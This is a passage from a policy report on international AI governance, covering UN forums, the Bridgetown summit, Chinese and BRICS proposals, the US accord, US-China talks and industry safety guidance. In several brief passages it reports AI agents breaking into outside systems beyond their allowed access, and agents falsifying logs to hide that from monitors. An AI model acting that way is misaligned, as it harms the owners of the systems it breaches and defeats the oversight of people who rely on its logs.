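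Supporters can reply that arms control has worked with imperfect definitions. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals according to their purpose and adds lists of specific substances, which members can update. Diplomats could do something similar for AI by first agreeing on a general prohibition and leaving the tests to a technical annex. The campaign notes that the organisation enforcing the convention published a report in March 2026 on how people might misuse AI for chemical weapons, so some of this work has begun. The reply is good for weapons assistance, where experts already know which tasks are dangerous, but weaker for AI that seeks power or improves itself, where no comparable list of dangerous tasks exists.

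Enforcement is the more serious difficulty. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, thinks seeking a treaty is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that society is losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that companies will carry on during the years it takes to negotiate. He would enforce existing EU law and hacking laws now, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. This is worth trying with or without a treaty, but it works only where prosecutors are willing to act and the company is within their legal reach, and a fine comes after the damage is done.

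Even a finished treaty might not stop a determined state. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. The red lines campaign nevertheless cites that convention as proof that states can cooperate despite mutual distrust. It also points to the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which smaller countries agreed without the largest military powers. These treaties show that a coalition can bind its own members, but they give less reason to expect other states to follow, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. A coalition on AI would have more leverage if it made market access conditional, as Macron has suggested, and if it were large enough for developers to care.

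The United States and China may be most likely to agree on narrow points where both fear the same accident. Their leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 their economic officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns. Neither step involves inspectors, but both suggest that the two countries can accept some limits despite their rivalry.

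The last objection is that an authority strong enough to enforce a ban could become dangerous. If it decides who may train powerful models, the companies and states that already have them will try to write the rules. They could end up with a legal monopoly, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers. Officials with access to the most capable models would also be attractive targets for spies.

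Supporters reply that power is already concentrated in a few companies that nobody elected, and that the authority would not need to own or run any models. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* pairs its prohibition with principles against monopolies and undue industry influence on regulation, and the Call for Control asks that oversight not widen the gap in access to AI. These aims are sensible, but neither text specifies who would sit on the authority's board, who could veto its decisions or how a small country could appeal. Governments have little reason to accept inspections before they know how these matters would be settled.

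## The United Nations case for a forum of all countries

Countries that have no frontier developer have the most at stake in who would control an international AI authority, because others would probably write the rules for them. The UN has spent the past few years building a forum where all 193 of its members can discuss AI. Its leaders are proposing a common approach to managing AI risks and help for countries that cannot yet test the systems they buy. The UN's work has not led to a ban, a limit on risk or a treaty.

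### From two resolutions to a forum

The General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed the March resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It encouraged testing before release and called on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. China proposed the July resolution, on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. The July resolution also called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, wording that suits China because it faces American limits on chip exports. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution.

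That September, the UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres, published its recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity*. The group found a "global governance deficit" and complained that compliance "often rests on voluntarism". It also looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

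The experts recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, and a network and a fund for capacity-building. They also wanted an exchange on technical standards, a global data framework and a small AI office at the United Nations. They considered an international agency with the power to inspect or enforce but did not recommend creating one yet.

Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue a few days later in the Global Digital Compact. Guterres called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance" in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*. UNESCO had adopted its Recommendation three years earlier, but without the United States.

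Governments took another eleven months to settle the details. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). The panel has a three-year remit, but Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue has a mandate for only two meetings, one of which has already taken place.

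### What the Geneva Dialogue agreed

The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A minister whose country has few engineers and an unreliable power supply may reasonably worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. Governments would also receive much of the aid for capacity-building.

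All UN members could attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came. The United States took part, though only at working level. Tanner and colleagues record a speech by a White House adviser about adoption and economic growth, although Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe the country as absent.

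The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary afterwards. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI can help countries develop if they weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment is essential.
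- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout a system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

Probably no government would object to any of this. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's four themes, yet none of the four areas covers which tests a model should pass, who should run them or what should happen if it fails. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), from a similarly named ITU meeting a year earlier, did list audit protocols and the governance of computing power as subjects to work on.

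Speakers in Geneva were more specific than the list of convergences. eTrade for all reports that panellists wanted safeguards throughout a system's life, not just during training, and that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. A country can have many AI users but nobody able to check the systems they use. Urvashi Aneja, who heads the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, told the meeting that this lack of "oversight capacity" was one of the least-discussed divides in AI.

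The meeting left the most contentious subjects open. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* recounts that civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include red lines in their summary, prohibiting biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that increases CBRN threats. None of these prohibitions appears among the areas of convergence. Aneja and Gupta found that participants also said little about warfare or domestic surveillance. Participants all agreed that capacity was necessary but did not settle who would pay for it. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, told the meeting that existing commitments needed financing and measurable progress.

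### What Bridgetown asked for

By September 2026, Guterres wanted a full international summit on AI, but he told reporters there was no time to prepare one for that month's gathering of world leaders, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Ten weeks later, he and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted a smaller summit in Bridgetown, with about 150 participants expected. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that they held it because AI models had hacked websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He said the UN and Barbados thought that countries exposed to such risks should help decide what to do about them. The agenda did not include military uses.

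The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, to give every country access to a basic level of computing power. According to Mottley, participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The initiative was presumably the Call for Control, since Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded that call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*).

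Guterres's main request was for a multilateral AI risk management framework, but reports differ on how much he asked of governments. allAfrica (2026), which carries the UN's news service, quotes him as calling on them to "begin discussions" on the framework. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* quotes him as asking them to develop it within the next year. Governments could satisfy the first request with a single meeting, but the second would require a finished text by November 2027.

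The UN news service lists six elements of the framework:

1. shared safety measures;
2. common approaches to testing;
3. clear safeguards and standards;
4. basic transparency requirements;
5. independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
6. support so that every country can put the other elements into practice.

In his description for Goldberg, Gill adds common terminology, lessons from serious incidents and near misses, and advice on handling the risks that remain after a country has taken precautions. The country could, for example, insure against those risks or make its infrastructure more resilient on the assumption that some will occur. Gill also wants the framework to cover AI in ordinary use, because a model far behind the frontier can still do harm if a government deploys it carelessly.

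Suppose a small country's central bank wants an AI agent to screen payments for fraud. The bank could look up another country's test results and understand them, because both countries use the same terms and methods. It would then test the agent on local payments, which the foreign testers never saw. If the agent wrongly blocked too many remittances from relatives abroad, the bank could ask for changes or buy a different one. If the bank deployed the agent and it later tried to send money without approval, the bank would report the near miss so that others could check their own agents.

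The bank could do all of this without an international law. Global Issues quotes Gill as saying of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety systems and could make different choices. WAM (2026) reports that Guterres also said it would not be a "one-size-fits-all" model. This makes the framework easier to accept, but it is unclear what independent oversight would mean without regulation. An overseer might publish test results or comment on how countries apply the framework, but only a government could force a developer to open its laboratory. The UN has not said who the overseer would be.

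Mottley went further than the framework. She agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted this "kill switch" to be a condition of sale. It would help if a system Barbados had bought malfunctioned, although a hospital relying on that system would need a backup. It would not stop an agent attacking from a server abroad, because the attacker might not be a supplier to Barbados.

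Governments have several chances to continue the work in 2027. The second Dialogue is in New York in May, Switzerland hosts an AI summit in June, and the G20 meets in Manchester in December. The Dialogue is the obvious place to negotiate the framework, but its current mandate ends with the May meeting, about six months before the deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework. Mediafax reports that Guterres will recommend the subject to his successor.

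### The Chinese and BRICS proposals

China and the BRICS group of emerging economies, which also includes Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa, have made similar proposals. Both support a central role for the UN and more technology for developing countries.

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points include assessing risks, building systems for testing and evaluation, matching controls to the level of risk, and sharing information about threats. The plan also supports the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue. It sets no capability threshold, and most of it concerns development, including infrastructure, data, open-source models and training for other countries.

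At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. China presents it as a way to narrow the "intelligence gap" and as an alternative to exclusive clubs. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of a Brookings discussion, experts there noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and some thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments. Some suggested that Chinese companies had done more to build other countries' capacity, by releasing open models, than Chinese diplomats had. China also works through the UN. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) lists it among more than 20 countries that had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network, which had grown to 27 centres by November.

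BRICS leaders issued their statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro, also in July 2025. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, wider access to technology and open-source cooperation, and they wanted each country to be free to regulate AI under its own laws. According to The Brew News, Guterres spoke at the summit and also asked for developing countries to get a fair share of AI's benefits.

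These proposals address a real need, but they also serve the governments behind them. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese models and chips is likely to buy more of them, and the complaint about exclusive clubs helps China argue against US export controls. For BRICS members that censor the internet or monitor their critics, the emphasis on sovereignty is a convenient defence against outside scrutiny. The UN would also gain influence from a framework that it coordinates, and Guterres insisted in Bridgetown that the UN has the legitimacy to lead.

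| | UN framework | China | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | Brings governments together and supports them | Main channel, alongside a new organisation in Shanghai | Centre of global governance |
| Safety | Comparable tests, lessons from incidents, independent oversight | Risk assessment, testing and information about threats | General support for managing risks |
| Capacity | A network of centres and a proposed fund | Training, infrastructure and open models | Wider access to technology |
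| What the sponsor gains | A leading role | Customers, and allies against export controls | Freedom to regulate as each member likes |

A developing country can reasonably accept help from all of them, but it should be careful about who teaches it to test models. Relying on a Chinese centre to evaluate Chinese models creates much the same problem as relying on an American company's own account of its product, so the country needs either its own testers or several sources to compare.

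### Why those at risk need a voice and the means to test

A model developed in California can help someone attack a power company in Kenya. Kenyans cannot vote for the officials who regulate the developer, and their parliament has little power over the company. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres compares the situation to an experiment on our own societies, "without a plan and without consent". Companies and their home governments receive most of the profit and tax from AI, so they have reason to accept risks that people elsewhere would refuse. A forum of all countries at least lets those people's governments object before the decision is made.

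Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, since nearly every country had adopted UNESCO's Recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions. He may have meant discussions outside the UN, which would fit the advisory body's finding that 118 countries had joined none of the main initiatives.

A voice in a global forum is of limited use to a government that does not understand the threats it faces. Gill, citing the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. These teams trace attacks, contain them and help victims recover. High-income countries have roughly twice the population of low-income countries, so they have about forty times as many teams per person. There are about 25 low-income countries,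 so even if the six teams are all in different countries, about 19 countries have none. The figures do not measure the quality of the teams, but a country without one will struggle to detect that an AI agent has broken into its tax office, let alone warn others.

Testing an ordinary system can be much cheaper than building one, and can be done without a data centre. Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot for its clinics, and the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 0.5% of questions in English but 5% in the local creole. If clinics ask it 10,000 questions a month in creole, it will give about 500 dangerous answers, compared with 50 in English. The developer may never have tested it in creole, because few of its customers speak the language. With some training and an agreed method, a few nurses could write 300 test questions in a week and would expect to find about 15 dangerous answers, enough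 to stop the purchase.

The chatbot example is invented, but it illustrates a real problem. On the eve of the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel reported in a brief that models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. Rich countries have a selfish reason to care. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in English but agrees in a less common language, an attacker in London can use a translation program to get its help. Local testers may find such gaps before attackers do.

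Capacity-building does not automatically make AI safer, though. Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is desirable in itself. A regional pool of chips could run safety tests, but governments may prefer to use it for new products, and a fund that pays for both will probably spend more on projects that bring ministers publicity. Companies also have an interest in wider access. Microsoft's Brad Smith told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but also that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. The case for capacity-building is strongest when the money goes to testers, incident teams and regulators. Donors could reserve a fixed share of the proposed fund for them.

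### The objection that universal forums are slow and weak

The UN is slow. Nearly 22 months passed between the Compact and the first Dialogue. If AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, as the UN's panel estimates, it grew roughly eight- to fortyfold in that time. The four areas of convergence in Geneva also support the complaint that a forum of all countries will agree only on what nobody objects to.

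Smaller groups have not been reliably faster, however. In Seoul, 27 countries promised to propose shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit but did not do so, although far fewer governments had to agree than at the United Nations. One member can block a text at the OECD, while the General Assembly prefers consensus but can adopt a resolution by majority vote. A large coalition could therefore pass a more demanding framework over a few objections. But the outvoted governments might include the United States or China, and a resolution would not bind them.

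Some parts of the framework can be useful without being demanding. Countries can adopt the same definition of a serious incident without agreeing on how to punish one. Even a modest common method would be a considerable improvement for a country that has none. Governments can also act without waiting for every other country. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue provide practical tools such as procurement standards and rules on what developers must disclose about their models. If thirty small countries put the same testing clause in their contracts, a company would have to take it more seriously than a request from any one of them.

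The objection is much stronger for limits on frontier models. A clause in a Caribbean government's contract will not stop a developer from training a dangerous model in Texas or Shenzhen, and the American and Chinese governments, which are best placed to do so, are unlikely to let the General Assembly decide for them. Guterres seemed to accept this in September, when he said that the countries with the most advanced AI should talk to each other and agree on common guardrails. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without US-Chinese cooperation on specific problems. One of them said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, and compared it to conducting an orchestra. That would still help the central bank and the health ministry, but it would not change who decides whether to build the next model.

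## The case for national choice and industry-led safety

The developer currently makes that decision, under whatever rules its government sets. The Trump administration wants to keep this arrangement. It has repeatedly told the UN that it will accept no international authority over AI, and in September 2026 it signed an accord in which six American companies promised to supervise themselves more closely. Much of the detailed advice on how companies can supervise themselves comes from forums that AI companies fund or belong to.

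### Washington's reasons

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. President Trump told the General Assembly much the same a year later, Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports.

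Kratsios (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He prefers updating existing rules for each use and sector to writing one code for all AI. Under this approach, a medicines regulator might oversee diagnostic software and a banking supervisor might oversee automated lending. He also said that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. In his view, officials can use safety as an excuse to centralise power, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.

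Another reason is rivalry. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. An authority in which China had a vote might write rules that suited Chinese products or slowed American ones. Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" the day before his 2026 speech, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

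Both men also doubt that the most serious risks are real. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", and that Trump said the people warning about AI are the same ones who warned about global warming. This is the weakest of the reasons because it concerns who gives the warning rather than what AI systems can do. It is also hard to reconcile with the administration's own accord, in which it asks companies to watch for biological and chemical threats.

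The administration does accept some cooperation. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told an Atlantic Council event in June 2026 that officials saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though they had not decided how. The administration also doesn't object to shared standards if they are American. According to CSIS, a July 2025 executive order on AI exports is meant to spread American technology, standards and governance models worldwide. Kratsios told his audience in New Delhi that a country gains real sovereignty over AI by quickly adopting the best available components, and made clear that he meant American ones.

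A country that follows this advice can write its own rules but still depends on a foreign supplier and that supplier's government. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

### The White House accord

The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements at home too. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the federal government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing or clearance. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify what officials should do with the model in those 30 days, beyond deciding whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has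 separate agreements with five developers, but it is unclear whether its tests will be connected to the 30-day window.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, because Trump had decided that his government would stop using the word "artificial". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* uses nearly the same term for AI that far surpasses people, so a reader comparing the two texts could easily think the White House had agreed to regulate what the declaration would prohibit.

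The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
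2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The auditor independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

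The first layer is valuable because, like the Paris Call's promise on shutdown, it covers training. The third is less demanding than it looks, since the auditor only has to compare the controls with the company's own intentions. Suppose a developer's policy is to investigate an agent after its tenth attempt to enter an outside network. If the alarm always sounds at the tenth attempt, the auditor can write a clean report, even though one successful attempt might shut down a hospital. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so two clean reports may mean different things.

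None of the four layers obliges a company to stop training a model or to withhold it, although all six companies except Nvidia had promised this in Seoul. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027, and that report would be a natural occasion to propose a law.

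### The talks with China

The United States would rather deal with China directly than through the UN. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* explains why such a channel might help. If an American company's AI agents accidentally got into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

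The two governments still have to define an incident and decide who will respond on each side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said each would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The White House accord contains no such requirement. The direct channel that the administration prefers to global regulation may therefore depend on the kind of binding national rule it has avoided.

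Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next round to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier, the US government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

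The day after the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first would cover a drone that selects a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

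### What the industry and mixed forums ask of companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) advises each developer to identify the severe risks its models could pose, explain how it will test for them, describe its safeguards and assign responsibility for decisions within the company. This advice is close to what companies promised in Seoul, and both let each developer set its own limits.

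The Forum announced in March 2025 that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that finds a trick for getting weapons advice out of its model can warn the others, who can then test their own models before the trick spreads. The company could hardly publish such a warning, and circulating it at a meeting of 193 governments would be risky. But outsiders cannot tell how much the members share, and developers outside the Forum may not be warned.

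Two other bodies have written about AI agents, for the companies that use them as well as those that build them. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) asks companies to monitor agents while they work and to intervene before a mistake does harm. How closely they should watch depends on the stakes, whether the action is reversible and what the agent can do. If an agent in an accounts department only drafts payment reminders, a clerk can check a sample each week. If the agent can send €50,000 to a new supplier, a person should approve the payment first, because companies seldom recover money sent to a fraudster.

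The World Economic Forum, a foundation whose members are mostly large companies, focuses more on the stage before deployment. In *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, it asks companies to classify each agent by features such as role, autonomy and authority, test it in realistic conditions, and match the safeguards to the results. The accounts agent might at first only propose payments, then make small ones, and gain more authority if its record is good.

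This advice is sensible for most businesses, but it works less well if an agent hides what it does. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to conceal this by falsifying logs. A company that monitored its agents by reading those logs might have seen nothing wrong.

### Why companies and national governments may do it better

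Developers know their own models best. Their engineers can examine unfinished versions, read internal records and change a model the same day, while a regulator may not know that the model exists. Developers can also revise a test within hours, while the parties to a treaty might need years to amend an annex. An international rulebook written in 2023 would probably have focused on what a chatbot could tell its user and offered little protection against hundreds of agents working together.

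Differences in how countries oversee AI can be useful, because nobody yet knows which kind of oversight works best. If one country relies on outside auditors, another on a government laboratory and a third on lawsuits, each can copy what succeeds elsewhere. If a single authority set the tests for every country and chose the wrong one, they would all miss the same danger.

A global regulator might also protect large companies from competition, as Kratsios fears. Suppose a licence costs €20 million per model in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.2% of the budget of a developer that spends €10 billion a year, but 40% of the budget of a start-up that spends €50 million. If every country required the licence, the start-up could not escape the cost by moving. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would exempt most start-ups. Self-regulation can also protect large companies from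 competition, since the six companies that signed the accord plan to meet and set safety standards themselves.

The worry about rivals is most justified for inspections, because a spy could use them to learn how a developer guards its model weights. A hostile government could also use a seat on the authority's board to delay a competitor's model. The worry is a weaker reason to stay out of talks on standards, because Chinese companies will keep trying to shape those standards and will probably find it easier if the Americans are absent.

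### Companies as their own judges

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability shortly before a launch has to weigh a risk to strangers against its own revenue. An outside auditor helps, but less if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Supporters can point out that investors rely on financial audits that companies pay for, but the accountants who do them work to legal standards and need a licence, which they can lose. The accord provides for neither standards nor licences of this kind. Its board committees may be independent of management, but directors normally answer to shareholders, who have a stake in the launch.

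A better reply is that companies have selfish reasons to be careful. A scandal drives away customers, and a disaster could bring the strict regulation that the industry fears. These incentives should discourage harms that are frequent and easy to trace, but they are much less reliable for the rare catastrophes that liability law also fails to deter.

Some of the companies have asked for more than voluntary promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Anthropic proposed in July 2025 that large developers should be legally required to publish their safety frameworks. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei went to the UN in September 2026 to ask for oversight. Their companies signed the White House accord six days later, and the Paris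 Call in November. These positions are compatible, because a company may want a law that would bind its competitors too, and sign voluntary texts until there is one. It may also hope to influence the law, which is a reason for legislators to consult its engineers but not to let its lobbyists write the bill.

### Harm that crosses borders

Guterres argues that national measures are not enough because AI systems and their risks cross borders. According to VOA, Australia says an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

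Defenders of national choice can answer that preventing such break-ins does not require a global regulator. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so good laws in those two countries could protect everyone else. An American rule that kept agents from escaping during tests would help Australians as much as Americans, and Congress could pass one without UN approval.

The answer is right about what the two governments could do, but it gives other countries little assurance that those governments will act. Trump treats the lead over China as a reason not to slow down. His government is also an important AI customer, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer that refuses a military use on safety grounds could therefore lose federal business. Countries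 such as Australia would have more reason to trust national regulation if the United States made the accord's audits compulsory and required its developers to report serious incidents.

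## What the recommendations have in common

Several of the international texts also recommend outside audits and incident reports, which would make American self-regulation easier for other countries to trust. Several also call for AI that is safe, transparent and accountable. The texts share much of their vocabulary but overlap less in what they would require of developers and governments.

### Nine requests in six texts

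The table compares six texts that deal directly with how developers should behave or how governments should supervise them. "Asked" means the text names an act and leaves little room to refuse it. "Asked with conditions" means the text adds a phrase such as "as appropriate" or "work towards", or only recognises that the act would be valuable. "Absent" means the text does not name the act. Human oversight means people supervising an AI system, and security means protecting the system itself, the older sense of the word.

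| Request | OECD Recommendation | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments | Council of Europe convention | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Asked with conditions | Absent | Absent | Asked with conditions | Asked | Absent |
| Risk management through the life cycle | Asked with conditions | Asked | Asked | Asked | Absent | Asked with conditions |
| Testing before release | Absent | Asked | Asked | Asked with conditions | Asked | Asked with conditions |
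| Independent evaluation | Absent | Asked | Asked with conditions | Absent | Asked | Asked with conditions |
| Security | Asked | Asked | Asked | Asked with conditions | Absent | Absent |
| Disclosure | Asked with conditions | Asked | Asked with conditions | Asked with conditions | Asked | Asked |
| Incident reporting | Absent | Asked with conditions | Absent | Absent | Asked | Asked with conditions |
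| Ability to shut down | Asked with conditions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Asked |
| Accountability | Asked with conditions | Asked with conditions | Asked | Asked | Absent | Asked with conditions |

Some of these verdicts are close. The Paris signatories want independent evaluation across a model's life cycle, but they don't say that any test must come before release. Their text, published on Government.nl, has "security" in its title but doesn't call for protecting model weights. It only suggests that incentives could encourage safety and security from the design phase onwards. Parties to the Council of Europe's convention must exchange information about significant risks, which is a vaguer requirement than reporting incidents. The G7 tells developers to follow the whole Hiroshima code "in line with a risk-based approach", so even its firm requests leave them some discretion.

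Disclosure is the only request that appears in all six texts. Risk management, testing before release and accountability each appear in five. No request appears without conditions in more than three texts.

Firm wording is also a poor guide to how much the signatories committed to do themselves. The Call for Control has no conditional requests, probably because its leaders were mostly asking companies and other governments to act. Five of the nine requests are conditional in the OECD Recommendation, which needed every member's consent. Five are also conditional in the Paris Call, which needed signatures from the companies that would have to do the work.

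### What researchers have counted

Researchers were comparing AI principles long before most of these texts existed. They usually do this through content analysis, which means reading a set of documents, labeling each passage that expresses a certain idea, and counting the labels.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI principles or guidelines and grouped their wording under eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency was the most common (73), followed by justice and fairness (68), preventing harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in 6. Companies wrote 19 of the documents, government agencies 18, and intergovernmental and supranational organisations 8. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued one of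 its own.

A year later, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorted the principles in 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Fairness appeared in every document, safety and security in 81%, and human control of technology in 69%.

Later studies concentrate more on official texts. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares texts from the EU, the United States, China and the engineering association IEEE by counting mentions of each principle. In one set of texts, privacy and transparency received the most emphasis, and mentions of fairness rose by 45% between 2018 and 2023. Longer documents tend to contain more mentions, so part of that rise may be due only to officials writing more.

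Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, studied 13 documents that EU bodies and international organisations issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The OECD Recommendation contained 39 of the concepts, so nearly half of its content recurred in the other five. (The paper is inconsistent about the sixth document, which is a UN report in its description of the method and the Council of Europe's convention in its results.)

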